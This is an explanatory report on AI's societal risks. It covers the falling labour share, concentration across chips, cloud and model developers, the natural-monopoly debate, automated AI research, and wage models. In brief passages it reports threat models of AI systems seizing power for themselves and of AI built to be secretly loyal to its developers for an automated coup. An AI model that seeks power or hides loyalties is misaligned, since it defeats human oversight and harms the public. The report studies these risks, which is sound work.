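# Assessing the societal risks of AI beyond job losses: economic disruption, concentrated power and national security

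## What the assessment covers and how its steps connect

Researchers who study the societal risks of artificial intelligence (AI) try to work out what could go wrong for a society if machines became able to do much of the work that people now do, and how bad it would be. Lost jobs are the most familiar risk, but a few owners could also take a much larger share of income and control, tax systems and financial markets could become less stable, governments could come to need their citizens less, and the balance of force could shift between and within states. Few of these harms have yet appeared at full scale, so judging them requires combining measurements of today's economy with arguments about cause and effect, and keeping track of which is which.

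### The basic terms

Economic power is the ability to direct resources by hiring, investing, buying or refusing to sell. Political power is the ability to make or shape decisions that bind everybody, such as laws and budgets. Coercive power is the ability to make people comply by force or the threat of it, and it now includes the ability to disable an opponent's computers. Market power, which is narrower than any of these, is a firm's ability to keep prices above competitive levels or shut out rivals. A firm may have market power without political power. For example, a dominant maker of hospital software can overcharge every hospital in a country but have no say in that country's foreign policy.

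Concentration of power means a rise in the share of important decisions that a few people or organisations can make without others' consent. In extreme power concentration, a very small group makes nearly all important decisions about the future. The world is a long way from that. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, the largest national economy accounts for at most a quarter of world GDP, and every company's share is below 1%.

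The central economic quantity is the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Its value depends on which official series one uses. The rest of income goes to the owners of capital, which includes buildings, machines, software and land. For AI, a large part of that capital is compute, the computing capacity needed to train and run models. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters (the numbers set during training), so that others can run it themselves. Publication spreads the capability more widely, and the developer cannot reverse it.

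Catastrophic harm is harm above a stated threshold, such as a number of deaths. Researchers choose different thresholds, so a probability of "catastrophe" means little without the threshold used. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and such a loss need not involve any deaths. Lock-in is an arrangement of power or values that those living under it can no longer change. It can turn an ordinary harm, such as a bad government that people would otherwise outlast, into an existential one by making it permanent.

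### From income to political influence

The economic chain starts when an AI system can do a task for less than a worker's wage. The employer then has a reason to switch, and if it does, money that would have gone to the worker goes to whoever owns the model, the chips and the data centre. In earlier waves of automation, displaced workers moved into tasks that machines could not do. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that workers will still have this option, because AI could compete with people across nearly all cognitive work.

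Workers who are easy to replace have less bargaining power. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the boycotters have money to withhold. Governments have also needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, treat that need as a main reason why states built schools and widened political rights. Their example of a government without that need is the rentier state, which lives mainly on oil or similar revenues, can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and has less reason to listen to anyone else. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might become similar. They call the whole process gradual disempowerment, meaning that people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any sudden takeover.

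The economist Roger Myerson raises a similar worry in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He divides workers into "networkers", who could do their jobs from home during the pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present. He argues that motors and telecommunications raised the share of networkers in the twentieth century, and that this larger literate middle class may have helped democracy to spread. Generative AI is best suited to replacing networkers, so large organisations could grow even larger with fewer people directing them.

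Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. Voters can tax AI profits and share out the revenue, ordinary households can own capital, and competition between AI firms can pass the gains to customers as lower prices. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that AI could make governments more transparent and help citizens pool their preferences. The steps describe what would happen if nothing intervened, and how strongly each one leads to the next is an empirical question.

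### From capability to force

AI also affects the use of force directly, even if incomes don't change. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow him. Kulveit and colleagues point out that automation weakens both checks, while AI surveillance makes it easier to stop a protest before it grows. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A group that could do comparable work with AI systems would have to persuade far fewer people that its aims were acceptable. The profile's routes to an automated coup include military systems that developers train to obey one official rather than the law, systems secretly loyal to whoever built them, and hacking.

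Countries have a reason to race each other to automate, because a state that relies on human analysts and soldiers may fall behind one that does not. The risk from criminals and terrorists comes from the expertise AI gives them. For example, a model that can find a software flaw for the owner to repair can also find it for a thief. Defenders get the same tools, so whether the public ends up safer depends on who has the better system first and who installs it faster.

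The economic and security chains reinforce each other. Wealth pays for the compute that military and police systems run on, and a government with automated police has less to fear from a general strike. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, could speed up both chains by widening the lead of whichever developer achieves it first.

An assessment follows these chains in order because each step needs the result of the one before. It starts with who owns the models, chips and data centres, because predicting where income will go requires knowing the owners. Estimates of how much income moves feed the estimates of tax revenue and financial risk, and all of these bear on whether wealth becomes political control. The assessment then turns to security within states, between states and for the public at large. Only then can it compare its results with the catastrophic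 scenarios and use them to choose countermeasures. Each step also needs its own evidence. A firm's high share of the chip market, for instance, does not show whether that firm could sway an election.

### Why job counts are a poor guide

The assessment needs these extra steps because employment can hold steady while everything else in the economic chain changes. In an invented economy with 100 workers, pay is taxed at 30% and owners' income at 15%. AI raises output by half, nobody loses a job, and every worker's pay rises by 10%.

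| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People in work | 100 | 100 |
| Output | 100 | 150 |
| Workers' pay | 60 | 66 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 84 |
| Labour share | 60% | 44% |
| Tax revenue as a share of output | 24% | 21.6% |
| Part of tax revenue that comes from pay | 75% | 61% |

News reports of full employment and rising wages would be accurate, even though the owners' income has more than doubled, the state collects a smaller share of output, and it depends less on its workers for revenue. Myerson makes the general point without numbers, agreeing with economists that new jobs tend to replace old ones but adding that wages may end up lower and owners' share of income larger. People can also lose political control without noticing. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, described to 80,000 Hours a future in which people keep voting and getting richer while a handful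 of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment among themselves.

This matters because the job figures so far show fairly little disruption. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, though it found a 19% employment gap for young workers. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists: eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. Even if the eight are right, the steps in the economic chain could still occur.

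Even the risk to jobs is hard to measure. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of which jobs are "exposed" to AI. Some use records of what people do with chatbots, while others use judgements of what AI could do in theory. The measures differ most for the occupations that everyone wants to flag as at risk, such as telemarketers and tax preparers.

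### The "We Must Act Now" statement

On July 13, 2026, a group of economists responded to this uncertainty with a public warning. The organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia (on leave at the AI company Anthropic) and Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their four-sentence statement says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It says this could bring risks, including large-scale job displacement, but also major gains in living standards. It ends by calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics and build what is needed to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

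Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the organisers' own release, reports more than 200 signatories at publication, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later Axios (2026) put the number near 2,000. The signatories are unusually varied. They include Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right, Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo, who have worked in government, and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *Economists, tech leaders warn AI could bring ‘large-scale job displacement’* also lists the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who has long thought that others exaggerate the dangers of AI.

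This breadth drew criticism. Axios called the wording "tight and vague", and the economist Noah Smith refused to sign because he could find no policy in it and did not want to endorse unknown ones in advance. In his Noahpinion post *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, he also attacks the one hint of a policy, the word "steer". He argues that inventors rarely know whether a technology will replace workers or make them more productive, and cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would soon be obsolete, after which their hiring and pay rose. Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's long-time co-author, declined for a related reason. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he objects to governing a technology before anyone knows its effects, and offers a rewrite that asks leaders to build the capacity to respond quickly. Korinek answers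 in the organisers' release that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late", because steam and electricity gave societies decades to adapt and AI may give them a few years.

The statement is weak evidence, and its defenders do not claim otherwise. It uses "may" and "could" and gives no probability or size for any harm. The only risk it names is job displacement. In the accompanying remarks, Agrawal says that concentrated wealth "is not predetermined", but the signatories did not sign those remarks. Their signatures do show that a very mixed group of economists takes a rapid transformation seriously enough to prepare for it.

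### Where people start from

Some researchers hold that economic and political harms are the main danger. IANS's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026) summarises a paper in which Daron Acemoglu of MIT argues that debate should move away from speculative fears about human-level AI and towards tools that help workers. Acemoglu, who helped revise the statement and then signed it, blames a concentrated industry whose business models favour automation. Unger and Narayanan's *Steering AI Beyond Automation* likewise treats full automation as one of several directions developers could choose. Kulveit and colleagues see even higher stakes, arguing that a slow, irreversible loss of influence would itself be an existential catastrophe.

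Others put loss of control over AI, or mass death, first. 80,000 Hours counts power concentration "among the most pressing problems in the world" but gives its top rank to AI systems that seize power for themselves. The usual argument is that these disasters allow no second chance, whereas a later generation can redistribute badly shared wealth. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, argues that people can recover from a cybersecurity failure but not from extinction, and that keeping a self-modifying system safe forever would require software to run without bugs for a century or more. The weak point in this ranking is that those who gain power might entrench themselves permanently, which would make the harm hard to undo, and 80,000 Hours itself expects them to try.

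Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), a Korea Times article by a researcher at Oxford, argues that manufacturing, law, banking and similar professions make up roughly 20% of the American and British economies, so even if AI doubled productivity there, total output would rise by only 20%. Child care, construction and hospitality would change little. Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who expects "both utopians and the doomers" to be disappointed because regulation slows adoption in health care, education and housing. But slow adoption is only partly reassuring. The Oxford researcher still expects wider inequality and a crash in the debt-laden data-centre boom. Attackers can also use AI without waiting for hospitals to adopt it,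 and Smith, who thinks that doing nothing may be the right economic policy, accepts that AI is a severe security threat.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises, then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of 9,182 pairs on existential risk, but in only 37% of 2,358 pairs on employment. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and a language model did the sorting, though two human coders checked a sample of the extracted arguments. In one pair, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree on two questions of fact and cause, namely whether the gains will concentrate and whether displacement will correct itself without policy. They also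 differ in how they weigh the benefits of the transition against the harm to stability, which measurement cannot settle.

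## Measuring concentration in the AI industry

Measuring concentration in the AI industry requires looking at each layer separately, because one company can dominate a layer while several compete in the next. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, contract manufacturers make them, cloud companies install them in data centres, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models on them, and other businesses build applications on top of the models. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes only parts of this supply chain as monopolistic or oligopolistic.

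### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one firm's share in per cent. In an invented market where four firms hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 100 for a hundred equal-sized firms. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one large firm raises the index more than a few medium-sized firms with the same combined share. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 in the four-firm example.

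*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026. That share alone contributes 6,889 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. The other 17% can add at most 289, if a single rival has all of it, so the index is between 6,889 and 7,178, about what 1.4 equal-sized firms would produce. The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's 2023 merger guidelines class a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, and their 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500. But the agencies use these thresholds to judge mergers, and US law does not forbid a company from growing to 83% by selling better chips.

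Showing that a firm can keep its prices high takes evidence about prices, not just a high concentration index. Nvidia's margins are some evidence that it can. Nvidia (2026) reported a gross margin of about 75% for the quarter to 26 April, so production costs took up about a quarter of its revenue. However, gross margin leaves out the cost of research, and a company that spends heavily on designing chips needs some margin to pay for it.

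### Shares in each layer

The index varies a great deal between layers, and within a layer it depends on what the shares measure.

| Layer | What the shares measure | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Value of sales, first quarter of 2026 | About 7,000 |
| Chip design | Computing power of existing AI chips | About 4,000 |
| Chip manufacture | Most advanced chips only | At least 8,100 |
| Chip manufacture | All contract manufacture | At least 3,600 |
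| Data centres | Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | About 1,150 to 1,700 |
| Frontier models | Four developers, assumed equal | 2,500 |
| Applications | No usable shares | Unknown |

The 83% figure for Nvidia rests partly on published accounts and partly on estimates of other designers' sales. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $75.2 billion for the quarter, and Fortune (2026) gives the networking part as $14.8 billion, which leaves $60.4 billion for computing products. If that is 83% of the market, all other designers together sold about $12.4 billion. No company reports this total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research organisation that tracks AI, estimates such sales from earnings reports, analysts and the press, and most of its 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. Nvidia's share would be 76% if rivals sold 1.5 times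 as much as the 83% implies, and 88% if they sold two-thirds as much. The uncertainty matters little here because the market is highly concentrated in either case.

The choice between money and computing power matters more. Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, but it values Google's in-house chips, called TPUs, at what Google pays its supplier Broadcom. On Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia sold about $17 billion of its H100 and H200 chips in the last quarter of 2024. In the same quarter, one type of TPU provided Google with 24% as much computing power as those chips, at 4% of the cost. Measured by computing power, Nvidia has a little over 60% of the world's AI chips. Google's share by value could also rise without one extra chip, because Epoch AI plans to adjust its TPU prices as Google starts selling to outside customers such as Anthropic. Real growth also affects the shares.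 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* report that the computing power of TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, so a share from the start of the year may already be out of date.

The data are weakest for chip manufacture. Stead and Hobbs say that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. International Business Times reports a share of nearly 90% at the leading edge but just over 60% of all contract manufacture. These are secondary figures, and they differ only because they count different ranges of chips. TSMC's share also covers only some of the parts in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory, which other companies make, rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and the end of 2025. The logic dies, which do the computing, accounted for only 13–14%, but they are still a bottleneck because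 memory cannot replace them.

Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of AI compute, which looks too high. Epoch AI finds that those three plus Meta and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. For three of the five to hold two-thirds, Meta and Oracle would have to own less than 5% between them. Yet Epoch AI also estimates that all Chinese companies together own just over 5%, less than any single top American cloud company. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts the largest holding, Google's, at around 25%. If the other four had equal shares, the index would be about 1,150, and even a very uneven split would leave it below 1,800, so the data-centre layer is not highly concentrated by the agencies' standard.

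According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, so Google supplies one of its competitors. LPE Project, a forum for legal scholars, points out that a cloud company with its own models and applications could favour them over its customers'. Suppliers also depend on their customers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data cites Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Buyers that large can bargain with Nvidia, and Google already gets three quarters of its compute from its own chips.

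Applications are too varied for one index. A buyer of legal software cannot switch to a coding assistant, so each kind of application would have to be treated as a separate market. User counts are also inconclusive, because many people use more than one chatbot. New companies can enter the application layer fairly easily, but *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) notes that they often depend on a few incumbents for infrastructure. Those incumbents can also build their own models into software that customers already have.

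### Competition among model developers

The strongest evidence of competition is among model developers. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) counts roughly four companies at the frontier (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI). Four equal firms would score 2,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is highly concentrated. Their actual market shares are hard to calculate because the revenue figures are unreliable. Nvidia publishes its accounts every quarter, but Goldstein and Salib's figures for OpenAI come from the press and a data website. The paper gives revenue of more than $13 billion for 2025 and cites a report of an annualised rate above $25 billion by March 2026. Press reports about private companies often rely on unnamed sources, and an annualised rate scales up a short recent period, so neither number is a sound basis for calculating market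 share.

Goldstein and Salib argue that the high score does not mean much, because these firms keep overtaking each other. All four have had a plausible claim to the best model within the past two or three years. Nobody can say exactly how often the lead has changed, because the leader depends on the test. In September 2026, for example, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 on its index of general capabilities, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164. Newcomers have also overtaken an incumbent. In 2017 Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had more money and computing capacity than any start-up, but OpenAI and Anthropic later moved ahead of it.

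Open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge for older capabilities. Goldstein and Salib estimate that open-weight models generally lag behind closed ones by about six months. Epoch AI's newest estimate, from October 2026, covers only cyber capabilities. It found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A customer who can wait half a year can therefore use an open-weight model and pay only to run it, but the delay might matter a great deal to an attacker or a rival laboratory.

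Prices have fallen too. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) for its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is an eightfold cut in about four months. Goldstein and Salib put it at about eight months because they date o3 to January 2025, but OpenAI released it in April. The saving is smaller than the price per token suggests if a newer model uses more tokens for the same job. Goldstein and Salib also acknowledge that the frontier companies operate at a loss, which they attribute mainly to spending on research and growth. Investors may be partly subsidizing today's prices, which would make those prices a poor guide to what the surviving companies will charge.

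### The dispute over natural monopoly

Competition today could still end in monopoly if the costs of the industry favour a single supplier. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, conclude that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of production, and two firms would split the total quantity Q into Q₁ and Q₂, the condition is

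C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

AI seems to fit this pattern because training a model costs a great deal and answering one more question costs very little. A second developer has to pay for training again, while the first can spread its cost over more customers. User data could add to the first developer's advantage, because a popular product collects more data, which improve the next model and so attract more users. Scarce compute is another barrier. Marciniak notes that a company with its own cloud can reserve processors for itself and spread its fixed costs over many other services.

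Goldstein and Salib reply that training is cheap relative to the size of the market. In their illustration, a developer spends $1 billion on training and about $5 billion on answering users, and takes in more than $10 billion. These numbers meet the strict definition of a natural monopoly, because serving the same customers would cost one firm $6 billion and two firms a total of $7 billion. But the extra cost of about 17% is tolerable if competition brings better or cheaper models, and the revenue would cover both firms' costs.

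Goldstein and Salib also argue that the cost of catching up keeps falling, citing an estimate that better methods halve the cost of reaching a given capability every eight months. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost over $100 million to train. On this trend, matching it 21 months later would cost $100 million × 2^(−21/8), or about $16 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported just over $5 million for V3, a better model than GPT-4 released at about that time. Critics object that the $5 million excludes the research that made such a cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this, but reply that the research is now done and anyone can repeat the result at that price.

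The other part of the argument is mathematical. A model's error falls as a power of the compute used in training, roughly

error = k × C^(−α),

where C is now compute and α is small. With α at 0.05, to take an illustrative value, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute makes only about 12% more error. Followers can therefore get close to the leader while spending much less. How useful that is depends on the task, since a small difference in error could decide whether a model finishes a long piece of work or fails halfway.

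Goldstein and Salib say that the older analyses are out of date on user data. Developers now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training process strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct ones. This requires well-designed problems and virtual environments, which engineers can build without a large user base. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could matter again for work that a model has to learn in the real world, such as directing a human electrician.

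Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides looking at different markets. Goldstein and Salib cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that the compute cost of the largest training runs doubles every eight months. Over two years, the cost of competing at the frontier rises eightfold, while the cost of matching today's frontier falls to an eighth of its current level. Vipra and Korinek are therefore right to expect few firms at the very top, but many others can follow, as Goldstein and Salib argue. Goldstein and Salib's case is weaker on the supply chain, because they deliberately leave out what happens when one company owns the chips, the cloud and the model. They also accept that the markets for chips and cloud services look more concentrated than the market for models.

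The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* is even more optimistic, arguing that several years of investigations have found no durable market power or demonstrable harm. That counts against claims that AI is already a monopoly, but it is weak evidence about the industry's future, because costs and methods change every year. Goldstein and Salib would leave even a natural monopoly alone for now, since temporary profits reward innovation. Their argument fails if the profits last, and automated AI research is the main reason to think they might.

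### How automated AI research could make a lead last

Suppose two AI developers follow the same path, with one six months behind the other. If AI systems then make research four times as fast at both companies, the follower is still six months behind, but the leader's advantage is now equal to 24 months of research at the original pace. Tracking only the lag in months would miss this change. The leader might use its larger advantage to win the most valuable customers and buy more compute, or keep its best model private so that others have less to copy. The lag in months would then grow too. Stead and Hobbs include this process among the ways a few actors could gain extreme power. They describe a gradual version and a rapid one, in which AI systems improve themselves inside a single laboratory or country.

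Limited compute could slow the process. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, which has allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to expand their compute faster than the world total has grown. Once they use most of the world's AI compute, they can grow only as fast as chip production. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. A laboratory with AI systems doing research around the clock would still have to wait for chips and for experiments to finish. But a chip shortage also holds back the leader's competitors, and it could protect a leader that had already secured its supply.

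Data from inside the laboratories show automation growing very fast. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on their own) had recently been doubling roughly every month, valued at the prices outside customers pay. At that rate, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, which chip supplies could not support, so the trend has to slow. The figure also measures what goes into research, not the results, which may improve by much less than tenfold if a researcher runs ten times as many agents.

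For the feedback to sustain itself, each improvement in AI systems would have to produce another at least as large without extra people or chips. The evidence does not yet point to this. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. More hardware accounts for most of the growth, and better use of each unit of compute contributed a further factor of about 1.8. OpenAI also remains close to its competitors, although one would expect it to have pulled away if its heavy use of agents had already made the feedback self-sustaining. In September it led Anthropic by two points overall and trailed by three in software engineering, the skill closest to automated AI research. This comparison is weak because it covers one date and only models that outsiders could test, and a developer that had started such a process might well keep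 its best system private.

### Common errors in reading the figures

A company's stock-market value reflects the future profits that investors expect from every market it might enter, so it can be far out of line with the company's sales. Commentators nevertheless often treat it as a measure of market share. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but compete so hard that they keep only 1% as profit. Each would earn $100 billion, about as much as the most successful technology firms earn today, despite having roughly 15 times the revenue of Walmart or Amazon. Conversely, a start-up with hardly any sales can be worth billions if investors expect large profits later.

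Cross-investment between suppliers and customers causes a subtler error. Goldstein and Salib cite a Reuters report that Amazon and Nvidia took part in OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026. If a chip company invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends it on data centres full of that company's chips, the chip company's sales rise without any new money from outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data describes a similar circular arrangement, in which Nvidia's cloud service mostly runs on chips that it has sold and then rented back.

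Such ties also affect the HHI, which is calculated as if firms were independent. Three firms with 40%, 30% and 30% of a market score 3,400. If the first controlled the second, the true score would be 70² + 30² = 5,800, and a minority stake would put it between the two. Goldstein and Salib note that the large technology companies do not own or control OpenAI or Anthropic outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI clash as often as they cooperate. An analyst therefore has to check voting rights and supply contracts before treating two firms as one.

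People also infer political control from market share, though a firm can have one without the other. For example, TSMC's share of advanced chips gives it leverage over its customers and makes Taiwan a chokepoint in international politics. But TSMC is subject to Taiwanese law and buys its most advanced machines from other companies.

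## Estimating how much income moves from workers to owners

The value of owning chips, AI models and data centres depends partly on how much income AI shifts from pay to profit. Economists estimate that shift with mathematical models of how machines replace workers, and with statistics on the labour share, which is the share of national income that goes to workers. The mathematical models can cover machines that do not exist yet, but their results depend heavily on the modeller's assumptions. The statistics measure income people have actually received, which many things besides AI affect.

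The same identity holds in the models and in the statistics:

average pay = labour share × output per worker

If the labour share falls from 55% to 50%, output per worker has to rise by more than 10% for average pay to increase. If output per worker rises by 20%, average pay goes up by 9%, but if it rises by only 4%, average pay falls by more than 5%.

### The task model

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out a widely used model of automation in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). They treat production as a collection of tasks, such as checking an invoice or answering a customer's question. Firms give each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. Automation means machines become able to do a task that only people could do before.

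Automating a task affects workers in two opposing ways. Workers lose the task, so the same number of people compete for fewer tasks, and the labour share falls. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. But the firm's costs also fall, so it can sell more at lower prices, and its customers have money left over for other things. That raises demand for the tasks people still do, which is the productivity effect. Pay rises if the productivity effect is larger than the displacement effect and falls if it is smaller.

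The size of the productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker. Suppose a worker processes an insurance claim for $20. A system that does it for $19 and one that does it for $2 would both displace the worker, but the first saves the insurer only 5% and the second saves 90%. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry most about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace people. Better machines for tasks that are already automated displace nobody and raise output, so they tend to increase pay.

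New tasks push the labour share back up. Computers took over much clerical work, for example, but also created jobs for programmers. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that displacement reduced American demand for labour by about 0.5% a year between 1947 and 1987, and that new tasks raised it by about as much. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced demand by about 0.7% a year, and new tasks offset only half of that. They inferred these numbers from changes in each industry's labour share, so the estimates could be distorted by other causes of those changes, such as weaker unions. It is unclear who would do the new tasks created by AI. If an AI system can learn a new task as quickly as a person can, creating tasks no longer helps workers.

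### How easily capital replaces labour

The task model explains why the labour share moves. To calculate how far it moves when capital becomes plentiful, economists often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, L is labour, and a is the weight of capital in production. K is effective capital, which counts quality as well as quantity, so a chip that runs better software counts as more capital. The elasticity σ measures how easily capital replaces labour. At σ = 1 the exponents break down, and economists use the limiting case, Y = K^a × L^(1−a). If markets are competitive, so that a worker or machine earns what it adds to output, the two shares are in the ratio

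capital share ÷ labour share = [a ÷ (1−a)] × (K ÷ L)^((σ−1)/σ)

If the labour share starts at 55%, the ratio of capital income to labour income is 45 ÷ 55, or 0.82. If effective capital per worker then rises tenfold and the elasticity is 1.5, the exponent is 1/3, so the ratio grows by a factor of 10^(1/3), or 2.15, to 1.76. The labour share falls to 1 ÷ 2.76, or 36%. If the elasticity is 0.5 instead, the exponent is −1, so the ratio shrinks to 0.082 and the labour share rises to 92%.

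| Elasticity | Labour share after | Output per worker | Average pay | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | × 1.7 | × 2.8 | × 0.3 |
| 1 | 55% | × 2.8 | × 2.8 | × 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 36% | × 3.5 | × 2.3 | × 5.0 |

When the elasticity is low, capital is of little use without workers to operate it. A haulage company with ten trucks for every driver will bid up drivers' pay and earn very little from its trucks. When the elasticity is high, extra capital does the drivers' work, and most of the gain goes to the capital's owners.

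Average pay more than doubles in every row, even where the labour share falls by a third. More capital cannot reduce pay in this function, because it always makes each worker more productive. Pay falls only if automation also raises *a*, which happens when machines take over tasks. Forecasting lower wages therefore requires assuming such displacement, although more capital alone can lower the labour share.

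Most estimates of the elasticity from past data are below 1. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues (2022) collected more than 3,000 of them and found an average of 0.9, which dropped to about 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and weak methods. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014) are among the exceptions, with an estimate of about 1.25. If the lower figures also applied to AI, an abundance of AI would raise the labour share. But those figures are based on data about machines that needed people to run them. An AI system that can run other machines might be far easier to substitute for a worker, and researchers can't use historical data to measure how much easier.

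### What happens near full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh extend the task model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines automate progressively more complex ones. Wages can rise forever if enough harder tasks always remain for people, but they collapse if the tasks people can do have a maximum complexity and machines reach it.

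Korinek and Suh find that wages can also fall well before that point. Automation lowers wages by pushing workers into fewer tasks, while investment raises them by making the remaining workers more valuable. If companies learn to automate tasks faster than they can build the machines to do them, displaced workers compete for the remaining work and drive down pay. Shortages of resources in fixed supply, such as land, would make wages fall further.

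In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Restrepo works out where such an economy would settle. He separates bottleneck work, which is essential for continued growth, from supplementary work, which the economy could do without. As compute expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the rest. Wages then approach the value of the compute that could do the same job. If the compute needed for an hour of an accountant's work would earn $30 in its best other use, no employer has a reason to pay the accountant more than $30. Wages set this way could be good if compute is scarce, but compute can keep growing while the number of people cannot, so labour's share of income tends to zero. If AI did 99 times as much work as the whole human workforce, people would earn about 1% of total income, and output would fall by about 1% if they all stopped working.

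In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that wealth inequality would keep growing once AI and robots replace labour completely, and that only steep taxes on capital, coordinated between countries, could stop it. With labour replaced, nearly all income would come from wealth, and the rich would save more of it and often earn higher returns. The economist Thomas Piketty had already argued that wealth inequality tends to grow without limit unless governments redistribute. Many economists answered that returns fall as capital accumulates, because capital needs labour. Trammell and Patel think this answer was right about the past but will fail once capital no longer needs labour.

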